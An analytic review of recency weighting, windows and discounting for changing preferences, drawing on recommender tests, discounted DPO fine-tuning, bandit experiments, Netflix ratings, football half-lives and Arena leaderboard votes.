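Jagerman and colleagues built their tests from data from LastFM, a music site, and Delicious, a site where people saved bookmarks. They sorted each site's users into ten groups by their social connections, assuming that connected people like similar things. A single simulated user then took on the tastes of the ten groups one after another. Each switch was immediate in the abrupt version, while in the smooth version the old group's share of the mixture fell gradually as the new group's rose.

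At each step a recommender picked one of 25 items, only one of which the simulated user liked. It picked at random 20% of the time and otherwise picked the item it rated highest. The task was to estimate from its log how often each of ten other recommenders would currently pick the item the user liked. Each of those ten had trained on a single group, so it did well only while the user shared that group's tastes. The researchers found the true rate at a given moment by running each of the ten for 20,000 extra steps and averaging the results. The table shows mean squared errors over 20 repetitions, in units of 0.001.

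| Estimate | LastFM, smooth | LastFM, abrupt | LastFM, no change | Delicious, smooth | Delicious, abrupt | Delicious, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 6.029 | 7.787 | 1.183 | 0.312 | 0.469 | 0.022 |
| Window | 1.709 | 3.041 | 1.657 | 0.111 | 0.268 | 0.058 |
| Adaptive window | 1.565 | 2.881 | 1.407 | 0.116 | 0.260 | 0.045 |
| Discounting | 1.541 | 2.981 | 1.408 | 0.099 | 0.218 | 0.070 |
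| Adaptive discounting | 1.546 | 3.067 | 1.278 | 0.104 | 0.230 | 0.047 |

Under smooth change, discounting removed about three quarters of the pooled estimate's error on LastFM and about two thirds on Delicious. It also removed more than half of the error under abrupt change, although the bounds Jagerman and colleagues prove for their estimators assume that no jumps occur. The pooled estimate's error didn't keep growing as it would under steady drift, because the user's tastes moved from group to group instead of in one direction. The pooled estimate for each recommender settled near that recommender's long-run average reward, which was too low when the user's tastes matched the recommender and too high the rest of the time.

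When nothing changed, discounting raised the error by 19% on LastFM and more than tripled it on Delicious, from 0.022 to 0.070. The increase on Delicious was only 0.048, though, whereas discounting reduced the error there by 0.213 under smooth change. Discounting therefore gives a lower expected squared error than pooling on Delicious if the chance of such a change is above about 18%. On LastFM the threshold is 5%.

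The adaptive versions, which estimate the drift rate and set their memory length to match it, removed between a third and three fifths of this extra error. When tastes did change, their errors were within 10% of those of the fixed versions. Together these results are the best argument for the adaptive versions, since an analyst often doesn't know whether preferences are changing.

### A check on the cube-root law

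Under steady drift, the variance of an estimate with the best memory length is twice its squared lag bias. Jagerman and colleagues don't report bias and variance separately, but their results allow a rough calculation of the variance per response. When tastes stay the same there is no lag, so the window and the discounted estimate differ only in noise. On LastFM, the window held 10,000 responses, and the discount factor of 0.9999 gave an effective number of about 20,000. The difference between their errors, 0.249, should then equal the variance per response divided by 10,000 minus the same variance divided by 20,000, which puts the variance per response at about 5. On Delicious, the window held 50,000 responses, and the discount factor of 0.99995 gave an effective number of about 40,000. The variance per response there is about 2.4.

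If the noise is about the same when tastes change, any extra error under smooth change is squared lag.

| Estimate | Effective number | Variance | Squared lag, smooth change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM, window | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 9.6 |
| LastFM, discounting | 20,000 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.9 |
| Delicious, window | 50,000 | 0.048 | 0.053 | 0.9 |
| Delicious, discounting | 40,000 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 2.1 |

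Jagerman and colleagues searched for the settings with the smallest error, and both discount factors they chose gave a ratio close to 2. Their windows were further from the best length. By the same reasoning, the best windows for smooth change would have held about 17,000 responses on LastFM and 38,000 on Delicious, close to the 20,000 and 40,000 that match the chosen discount factors. With the best windows, discounting's lead over the window would shrink from about 12% to about 5%. The results agree with the law's balance between lag and noise, but confirming the cube root would take tests at several data volumes or drift rates.

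Abrupt changes produced 4 to 27 times as much squared lag as smooth ones, depending on the site and the estimate. With abrupt changes, the average squared lag grows in proportion to the window length instead of its square, so squared lag and variance are equal at the best window length, which would be about 6,000 responses on LastFM and 24,000 on Delicious. A window tuned for smooth change would therefore be too long for abrupt change on both sites.

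These window lengths don't carry over to ordinary comparisons, because the responses in these logs are unusually noisy. The old recommender showed most items only 0.8% of the time, and correcting for this multiplies a success on such an item by 125. A variance of 5 is twenty times the maximum for a single choice scored 0 or 1. With ordinary choices and the same drift, the best LastFM window under the cube-root law would be 2.7 times shorter, or about 6,000.

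### Discounted fine-tuning on artificial data

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO, their discounted version of direct preference optimisation, on an artificial problem with eight parameters and 16 possible answers. The data contained 20 comparisons from each of 100 periods. The true preference stayed fixed for 33 periods, rotated steadily over the next 33 until it rewarded entirely different features, and then stayed fixed again. They scored the trained model by the share of 100 new pairs it ranked correctly, averaged over ten runs.

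Ordinary DPO, which pools the data, did worst, behind discounting with γ = 0.7 or 0.9 and windows of 33 or 50 periods. The 33-period window ended up about as accurate as discounting but needed more training steps. Son and colleagues suggest that discounting learns faster because it can still use information from older comparisons. This is doubtful, because with γ = 0.9 only 3% of the weight falls on comparisons from before the preference settled. Discounting at this rate also had less data to learn from, with an effective 380 comparisons compared with 660 for the 33-period window. The difference in speed may have more to do with how the researchers rescaled the training steps for each method.

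Accuracy stayed above 80% for every γ tested between 0.5 and 0.97. Those two endpoints give the same variance as windows of 3 and 66 periods. The range includes 0.94, the value that the paper's theoretical formula gives for this problem. Accuracy was more sensitive to window length. A 10-period window eventually did about as well as the 33-period one, but results got worse as windows grew long enough to include the rotation. Son and colleagues conclude that discounting is easier to tune.

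The score probably accounts for some of this tolerance. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, so an estimate can lag far behind and still rank most pairs correctly. In the running example, the 26-week window gives an estimate of half the true gap but still ranks the right style higher. Squared error would show larger differences between the settings. The cube-root law doesn't apply to this test either, because the preference had stopped changing 34 periods before the end. The best window here covers all the data since then, and the 33-period window covers almost all of it.

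### Fine-tuning Llama 2 on changing labels

Son and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight language model from Meta. They compared NS-DPO with ordinary DPO, IPO (a related pooled method), and a version of DPO that adds the date to each prompt. They built drift into the data in three ways.

The first dataset paired survey questions on global issues with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Labels in the first 33 periods followed opinion in the United States, and those in the last 33 followed opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil. In between, the shares moved steadily from one country to the other. NS-DPO ranked more than 60% of the test pairs correctly, compared with around 55% for the pooled methods. Adding the date to the prompt made no meaningful difference. The researchers kept only answers whose shares differed by at least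 0.2 between the two countries, so the test left out the questions on which old data would still have been useful.

The second dataset used UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with several candidate answers. One reward model labelled the pairs before a switch at period 51, 66 or 81 out of 100, and another labelled them afterwards. The share of pairs on which the two models disagreed varied from 50% to 100%. The third dataset used prompts that invite harmful answers. Its labels rewarded helpfulness at first and safety later.

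In the second and third datasets, NS-DPO's lead reached about 20 percentage points when the change came late and most labels flipped. On UltraFeedback, the lead disappeared when 70% or fewer flipped. Both results are largely explained by how much of the training data agrees with the present preference. If a share s of the weight falls on comparisons from after the change, and a share f of the older labels have flipped, the weighted share of labels that match the present preference is 1 − f(1 − s). The table gives this share for the 10,000 UltraFeedback training pairs, using the paper's γ of 0.95.

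| New labels begin in period | All flip: pool | All flip: γ = 0.95 | 70% flip: pool | 70% flip: γ = 0.95 | Half flip: pool | Half flip: γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% | 65% | 95% | 75% | 96% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% | 55% | 89% | 68% | 92% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% | 44% | 75% | 60% | 82% |

If every label flips in period 81, four fifths of the pooled labels reflect the old preference, and ordinary DPO learns that preference. Discounting gives the new labels 65% of the weight, so NS-DPO learns the current preference. If only half of the labels flip, the current preference has a majority under either weighting. Both methods then tend to rank pairs correctly, and a larger majority does not raise the score.

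This count is only a rough guide because it treats all pairs alike. It suggests that the pooled estimate should already perform poorly when 70% of labels flip in period 81, but Son and colleagues report no difference at that level. Flips may have been more common among some kinds of answers than others, and a language model could learn the stable kinds from all the data.

Son and colleagues also trained both methods on UltraFeedback labels that never changed, and NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO. They conclude that discounting does no harm without drift. This isn't true in general, since discounting tripled the error on Delicious in the recommender tests. With 100 comparisons in each period, γ = 0.95 reduces the effective number of comparisons from 10,000 to about 3,850, which raises the standard error by 60%. The UltraFeedback test had little chance of detecting such a loss because it used 500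 pairs, which gave each accuracy a standard error of about two percentage points. Its labels also came from a reward model, which probably makes them more consistent than human choices, and extra data matters less when labels have little noise.

### Where discounting appears to fail

Tests with bandit algorithms give conflicting results on windows and discounting. According to *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015), Aurélien Garivier and Eric Moulines found that a window did slightly better than discounting and that both did far better than an algorithm that never forgets. But in *An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms*, Chen (2025) found that discounting failed even without drift.

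Chen used two sources of rewards. In the first, the nine options were groups of users from MovieLens, a film-rating site, and the reward was a rating drawn at random from the chosen group. In the second, the options were 80 products from a Japanese fashion site, and the reward was a click. Over 100,000 steps, Chen swapped the best two options with the worst two, either abruptly four times or gradually twice. The table shows regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, averaged over three runs.

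| Algorithm | Films, no change | Films, abrupt | Films, gradual | Fashion, no change | Fashion, abrupt | Fashion, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 4,718 | 5,763 | 5,612 | 2,175 | 2,180 | 2,177 |
| Discounting | 5,289 | 6,377 | 6,126 | 2,183 | 2,189 | 2,185 |
| Window | 1,525 | 4,299 | 2,473 | 2,157 | 1,772 | 1,970 |

When film ratings did not change, the windowed algorithm had only a third of the regret of the algorithm that kept all its data. Lag cannot explain this gap, because forgetting old data does not improve an estimate when nothing changes. The likely cause is the exploration rule. All three algorithms use an exploration bonus like the one in *PEARL*, which is larger for options with less data.

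Discounting changes this bonus more than it changes the estimate. At every step, the algorithm multiplies each option's total reward and number of tries by γ. The estimated reward is the ratio of the two, so it stays the same while an option goes untried. But the number of tries shrinks, so the bonus grows until the algorithm has to try the option again, even if it was clearly worse. Chen attributes the failure to this. Chen's window instead keeps the latest results for each option separately, however old they are, so an untried option's bonus barely grows.

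Chen's result is weak evidence about discounting for an analyst who fits a reward estimate to a fixed record of comparisons, because that analyst has no exploration bonus. The result is also weaker than it looks. Over three runs, discounting and no forgetting differed by less than two standard errors in every condition except the abrupt fashion test, where they differed by only 0.4% of the total, so discounting did about as badly as an algorithm that never forgets. The discounted score was useful under a different rule for choosing options. One of Chen's combined algorithms calculates a discounted score and a windowed score for each option and uses the higher one. It had the lowest regret after abrupt changes in the film test, at 2,511, although it did worse than the window alone in the other two film tests.

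Exploration can still affect lag, because it determines which data the estimate receives. In *PREFER*, Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026) simulated a shopper whose main interest moved steadily from one aspect of a product to another. Their system showed the shopper summaries of product reviews and updated its estimate of the shopper's interests from the feedback. With the same update rule, the system recovered well from the change when it chose review sentences partly at random, but less well when it always chose the sentences that scored highest under its current estimate. Both versions lagged, which Roy and colleagues attribute to feedback arriving only after each summary. But the system's updates also become smaller over time, which would slow its response to a late change, as shrinking steps do in Elo ratings.

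### Settings chosen with knowledge of the drift

In all the main tests, the researchers knew things about the drift that an analyst wouldn't. Jagerman and colleagues tuned each memory length against the true rewards. Chen set the window in proportion to the total number of steps divided by the number of changes, and acknowledges that this gave it an "oracle-like" advantage. For the sudden changes in the helpfulness and safety data, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change:

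γ = 1 − log(100)/(100 − change period).

The formula gives γ = 0.91 for a change in period 51 and γ = 0.76 for one in period 81. In both cases the old labels keep less than 1% of the weight, so the formula effectively uses the date of the change to exclude the old data. An analyst who knew the date could drop the old labels instead. After a change in period 81, that would leave 3,000 comparisons, whereas discounting with γ = 0.76 gives an effective number of about 1,100. The Llama 2 tests didn't include a window, which was the obvious alternative. The UltraFeedback and opinion tests are fairer on this point because they used γ = 0.95 regardless of the date of the change.

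The recommender results show roughly how much tuning matters. Suppose an analyst had used each site's window length on the other site. The variances and squared lags calculated above, together with the part of the error that doesn't depend on the window, give these approximate errors under smooth change, in units of 0.001.

| Site | Tuned window | Other site's window | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | 1.71 | 2.56 | 6.03 |
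| Delicious | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The gain over pooling depends on careful tuning on Delicious but not on LastFM. On LastFM, a window five times as long as the tuned one would still have less than half the pooled estimate's error. On Delicious, a window a fifth as long as the tuned one would lose most of the advantage over pooling, and if tastes stayed the same, that window would have about eleven times the pooled estimate's error.

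Poor settings can also make forgetting look worse than it is, as the very short windows in the *PEARL* tests may have done. A fairer test would choose each method's memory length as an analyst must, by checking which setting best predicts the next period's choices. None of these experiments did that, so their results are close to the best that forgetting could achieve with the drift they simulated.

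## What dated records of real choices show

Researchers can study how real preferences change by asking people the same question more than once, or by checking how well a model fitted to older choices predicts later ones. The results differ a lot between fields. Giving older ratings less weight made predictions of film ratings worse, whereas football forecasters predict best when the weight of a past result halves every one to four years.

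### Moral choices repeated within two weeks

Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six cases came up twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart, so a typical five-session record covers just over a week.

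Between 6% and 20% of answers to the repeated questions differed from the person's usual answer, depending on the case. A fixed preference can produce these rates. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a constant gap of 1.39 picks the less favoured patient 20% of the time, and someone with a gap of 2.75 does so 6% of the time. People changed their answers most on cases they found difficult, meaning those where their fitted gap was close to zero. Random noise alone would produce this pattern, because choices are most random when the gap is small, although Keswani and colleagues take it as a sign that the changes are not just noise.

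The repeated cases could in principle separate drift from noise, because noise affects answers given minutes apart as much as answers given days apart, while drift mostly affects the latter. But drift has very little effect on how often answers disagree. If a person picks a patient with probability p₁ in one session and p₂ in another, two answers from different sessions disagree more often than two from the same session, but on average only by (p₁ − p₂)². A move from 80% to 70% adds one percentage point to a disagreement rate of 37%. With one pair of answers of each kind from all 404 people on all six cases, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.4 points. The study's stability score can't distinguish drift from noise, because it combines answers from the same session with answers from different ones.

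Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was only −0.12, so the time between sessions accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in agreement. Even this small effect may not be continuing drift, because the longest gaps between sessions always involve the first one. If people were still getting used to the task during that session, agreement would fall with time even if their preferences stayed constant afterwards.

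Another of their measures adds up the changes in how much each feature matters to a person. In the least stable group, it rose over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. But the measure is a running total of squared differences between noisy estimates. Squared differences are never negative, so the total would rise even if nobody's preferences changed.

The clearest sign of ageing is that models predicted later answers less well, mainly for the least stable participants. The table gives the rise in the error rate, in percentage points, for each tenfold increase in the number of comparisons since training. The figures follow from the study's regressions for two kinds of neural network, one with a Bradley–Terry structure and the other an ordinary classifier.

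| Training session | Bradley–Terry, most stable group | Bradley–Terry, least stable group | Classifier, most stable group | Classifier, least stable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 9.0 |

The Bradley–Terry network aged faster for the least stable group in three of four cases, but the classifier did in only two. The researchers assigned people to that group partly because their session models disagreed, which makes faster ageing there more likely. Ageing also matters less than the differences between people. The Bradley–Terry network's error rate was on average 16 points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one.

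The study did not use recency weighting, and with so little data per person it might not have helped. Keeping only the latest of five sessions would multiply the standard errors by about 2.2.

### Recommenders and new items

Records from recommender systems cover much longer periods. In *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), researchers used ten years of listening records from about 10,000 users of a music and podcast service. They trained a model on data up to the start of 2022, then either left it alone or updated it every six months. The model left alone became less accurate than the updated ones. Adding a random fifth of the new data closed 38% of the accuracy gap between no retraining and full retraining after one year, and 42% after three. Selecting data that resembled the latest month's listening, while avoiding near-duplicates, raised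 these figures to 72% and 78%. These percentages don't show how large the gap was.

New songs and podcasts probably account for much of that gap. The catalogue grows every month, and a model trained on data up to 2022 has no data on anything released since. Changes in taste matter less, because the model takes a user's listening history as input and can adjust to some of those changes without retraining. Retraining also adds data, which would probably improve accuracy even if nothing had changed.

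The experiment shows that an old model performs worse than a retrained one, but it doesn't show that forgetting old data helps. The fully retrained model was a pooled fit to all the old data as well as the new.

Shopping data make it even harder to tell new items from new tastes. Bae (2026), in *MEMOIR*, studied Amazon reviews of electronics and of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In a given month, 92.2% of the items were new to the user. The mix of categories changed by an average of 0.795 between months, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). Both figures could be high without the pervasive drift that Bae describes, because people rarely buy the same headphones twice and a few purchases a month are weak evidence of someone's tastes. A person who buys one item a month, chosen at random from five equally liked categories, would score 0.8 on average without any change in taste.

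Bae's recommender summarises each month of a user's history separately to follow such changes. Removing the division into months lowered its main ranking score only from 0.0643 to 0.0633.

### Why discounting failed on Netflix

Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, analysed over 100 million star ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films between 1999 and 2005. Koren discounted older ratings exponentially, at different rates, in two standard types of recommender, and tested them on ratings that came after each user's training data. In both types, predictions improved as the discounting became weaker and were best with none. Koren gives no error figures for this comparison.

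Users' tastes changed over those years, but many of their old preferences persisted. Old ratings also contain information about the films, which discounting loses along with the outdated tastes. If many people gave two films similar ratings within a few days in 2001, the films probably appeal to the same kind of viewer, and this was still useful to know in 2005.

The loss matters because there is little data on each user. The average user gave about 200 ratings, and a rating typically differs by about one star from what the user's and the film's averages would predict. If 10 of the 200 ratings are for thrillers, their average has a standard error of 0.31 stars. Under steady drift, pooling is best until a preference has moved by about 1.4 standard errors, so this user's liking for thrillers could change by 0.44 stars before a shorter window would help. An average film has about 5,600 ratings,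 which lowers the limit for its popularity to 0.02 stars, so a single discount factor can't suit both user preferences and film popularity.

Koren got better results by keeping all the ratings and modelling the changes. The table shows the typical prediction error of simple models that use only user and film averages.

| What can change over time | Error in stars |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| Film averages, in steps of about ten weeks | 0.9771 |
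| Film averages, plus a gradual trend in each user's average | 0.9731 |
| All of these, plus an adjustment for each user on each day | 0.9605 |

About two thirds of the improvement comes from the daily adjustments, which capture temporary effects such as a user's mood or another family member using the account. These effects are closer to noise than to drift.

Most of these changes would cancel out of a reward gap, because they raise or lower all of a user's ratings together. Only the changes in film averages would affect it, and they account for a seventh of the improvement. The average rating on Netflix also jumped from about 3.4 to 3.6 stars in early 2004. Koren suggests that Netflix may have changed the wording attached to the stars or begun to recommend films that suited people better. New wording would largely cancel out of comparisons too, while better recommendations would change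 the sample of films people rated.

Koren's full model also lets each user's tastes change. Its largest version had an error of 0.8799, compared with 0.8911 for the same model without dates. Another of the models uses exponential forgetting, but only when it makes a prediction. A user's older ratings have less influence on predictions of what that user will like now, at a rate the model learns for each user. The fit gives prediction errors from all dates equal weight, so the model learns how films are related from the whole record. Together with averages that change over time, this forgetting reduced the error from 0.9002 to 0.8885.

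A reward model for a whole population usually has far more data per parameter than a model of one Netflix user, so discounting older data is more likely to help the population model. Koren's result is more relevant to personalised reward models, where each user provides only a few comparisons.

### Half-lives in football

Football forecasters often discount old matches, choosing the half-life that gives the best predictions. Ley, Van de Wiele and Van Eetvelde (2017), in *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength*, did this for ten models on results from the English Premier League and from national teams. For the Bradley–Terry model, the best half-life was 420 days in the Premier League and four years for national teams. Across all ten models, the best values ranged from 300 to 480 days for the Premier League and from three to four years for national teams. *Prediction of the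 FIFA World Cup 2018* (2018) also chose three years for men's national teams, and *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the FIFA Women's World Cup 2019* (2019) found that 500 days worked best for women's national teams.

The Premier League weighting is milder than a 420-day half-life might seem, because Ley and colleagues used only two years of past results for each prediction. The oldest matches still counted 30% as much as the newest. The effective number of matches was the same as in an equally weighted window of about 650 days. The mean age of the data was 293 days, compared with 365 for an equally weighted two-year pool.

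These half-lives allow a rough test of how the best memory length depends on data volume. Each Premier League team plays 38 league matches a season. Ley and colleagues predicted 4,268 competitive matches between national teams over about ten years, or roughly four a year for each of about 210 teams. Clubs therefore supply about nine times as much data. If clubs and national teams change equally fast, the half-life for national teams should be 2.1 times as long under the cube-root law for steady drift and 3.0 times as long under the square-root law for random-walk drift. The observed ratio ranges from 2.3 to 4.3 across the ten models, with a median of 3.0.

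That fits the square-root law well, and a random walk plausibly describes how teams improve and decline. But the close match is partly luck, because Ley and colleagues tried half-lives only in steps of 30 days for clubs and half a year for national teams, and nobody has shown that the two kinds of team change at the same rate.

The half-lives also imply a rate of drift. If we treat opponents' strengths as known and ignore draws, the square-root law implies that a club's strength typically changes by about 0.20 in log-odds a year, and a national team's by about 0.17. A change of 0.20 turns an even match into one with 55–45 odds. Duffield and colleagues estimate drift more directly, by fitting the settings of their drift models to past results in women's tennis, football and chess.

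A half-life from sport doesn't apply to other records unless the data volume is similar. If a preference changed as fast as a Premier League team's strength but an analyst had 100 comparisons a week, the best half-life would be about five weeks. In the US National Football League (NFL), where teams played 16 games a season, it would be about 1.8 years at the same rate of drift. At that rate, fitting each NFL season separately, as Bong and colleagues did, would leave out useful older games. The top teams in their end-of-season rankings differed from a public Elo ranking by 3.4 to 5.0 places on average. This difference doesn't show which ranking is better, because the Elo ranking also uses margins of victory and isn't the true order either.

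The ranking that FIFA, football's world governing body, used at the time probably discounted old results too quickly. It gave half the weight to a team's average result over the past year, and 25%, 15% and 10% to the three years before. The weighted mean age of the results was therefore about 1.35 years, compared with 2.8 years for the three-year half-life in the best model for national teams. Because the weights dropped in steps, the ranking also jumped when matches passed from one year to the next. Scotland was 50th in August 2013, 63rd in September and 35th in October. Ley and colleagues show that Scotland followed the same trend with smaller jumps under the smoother half-life weighting.

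### Old votes on Arena's leaderboard

Arena doesn't discount votes by age, and its weights, which offset how often each match-up appears, can make old votes count more. A retired model collects no new votes, so its match-ups make up a shrinking share of the record, and the weight of each vote in them can rise. Arena also keeps votes between retired and current models, on the grounds that they reduce the variance of the current models' scores.

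Arena takes dates into account in some cases. If a company tests a model anonymously before its release, Arena labels the score "preliminary" until it has enough votes from after the release. In July 2026 it restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from July 1 onwards, which removed two to three weeks of earlier votes. Arena gave no reason in its changelog. It also often gives updated versions of a model separate names, so that votes on the old version don't affect the new one's score.

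The more of the remaining votes a model has, the less drift it takes to make pooling unsafe. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. At that number, the standard error is about 0.06 in log-odds if the opponents' scores are known, and pooling is best until the preference has drifted by 0.09, or about 16 points on the chess scale. With 100,000 votes, the limit is only 1.6 points. The earlier analysis by Chen, Zheng and Zhu supports pooling because it found no trend in how often the stronger model won during 2024, but it averaged over many pairs, so small trends for individual models could have cancelled out.

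Retired models are harder to deal with because they get no new votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that retiring models makes the rankings less reliable, and criticises Arena for having retired many without notice. Under its current policy, Arena promises a public list of retired models. If voters or prompts change after a model leaves, its score still reflects the earlier conditions, while its rivals' scores partly reflect the new ones. Discounting old votes can't fix this, so Arena would have to bring the model back, as it did with the March 2023 release of GPT-4.

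Small changes in the weights can affect which model ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. The researchers looked for the most influential votes, so removing the same number of old votes at random would rarely have this effect. But discounting changes the weight of almost every vote, so when the leaders are nearly tied, the choice of half-life could decide their order.
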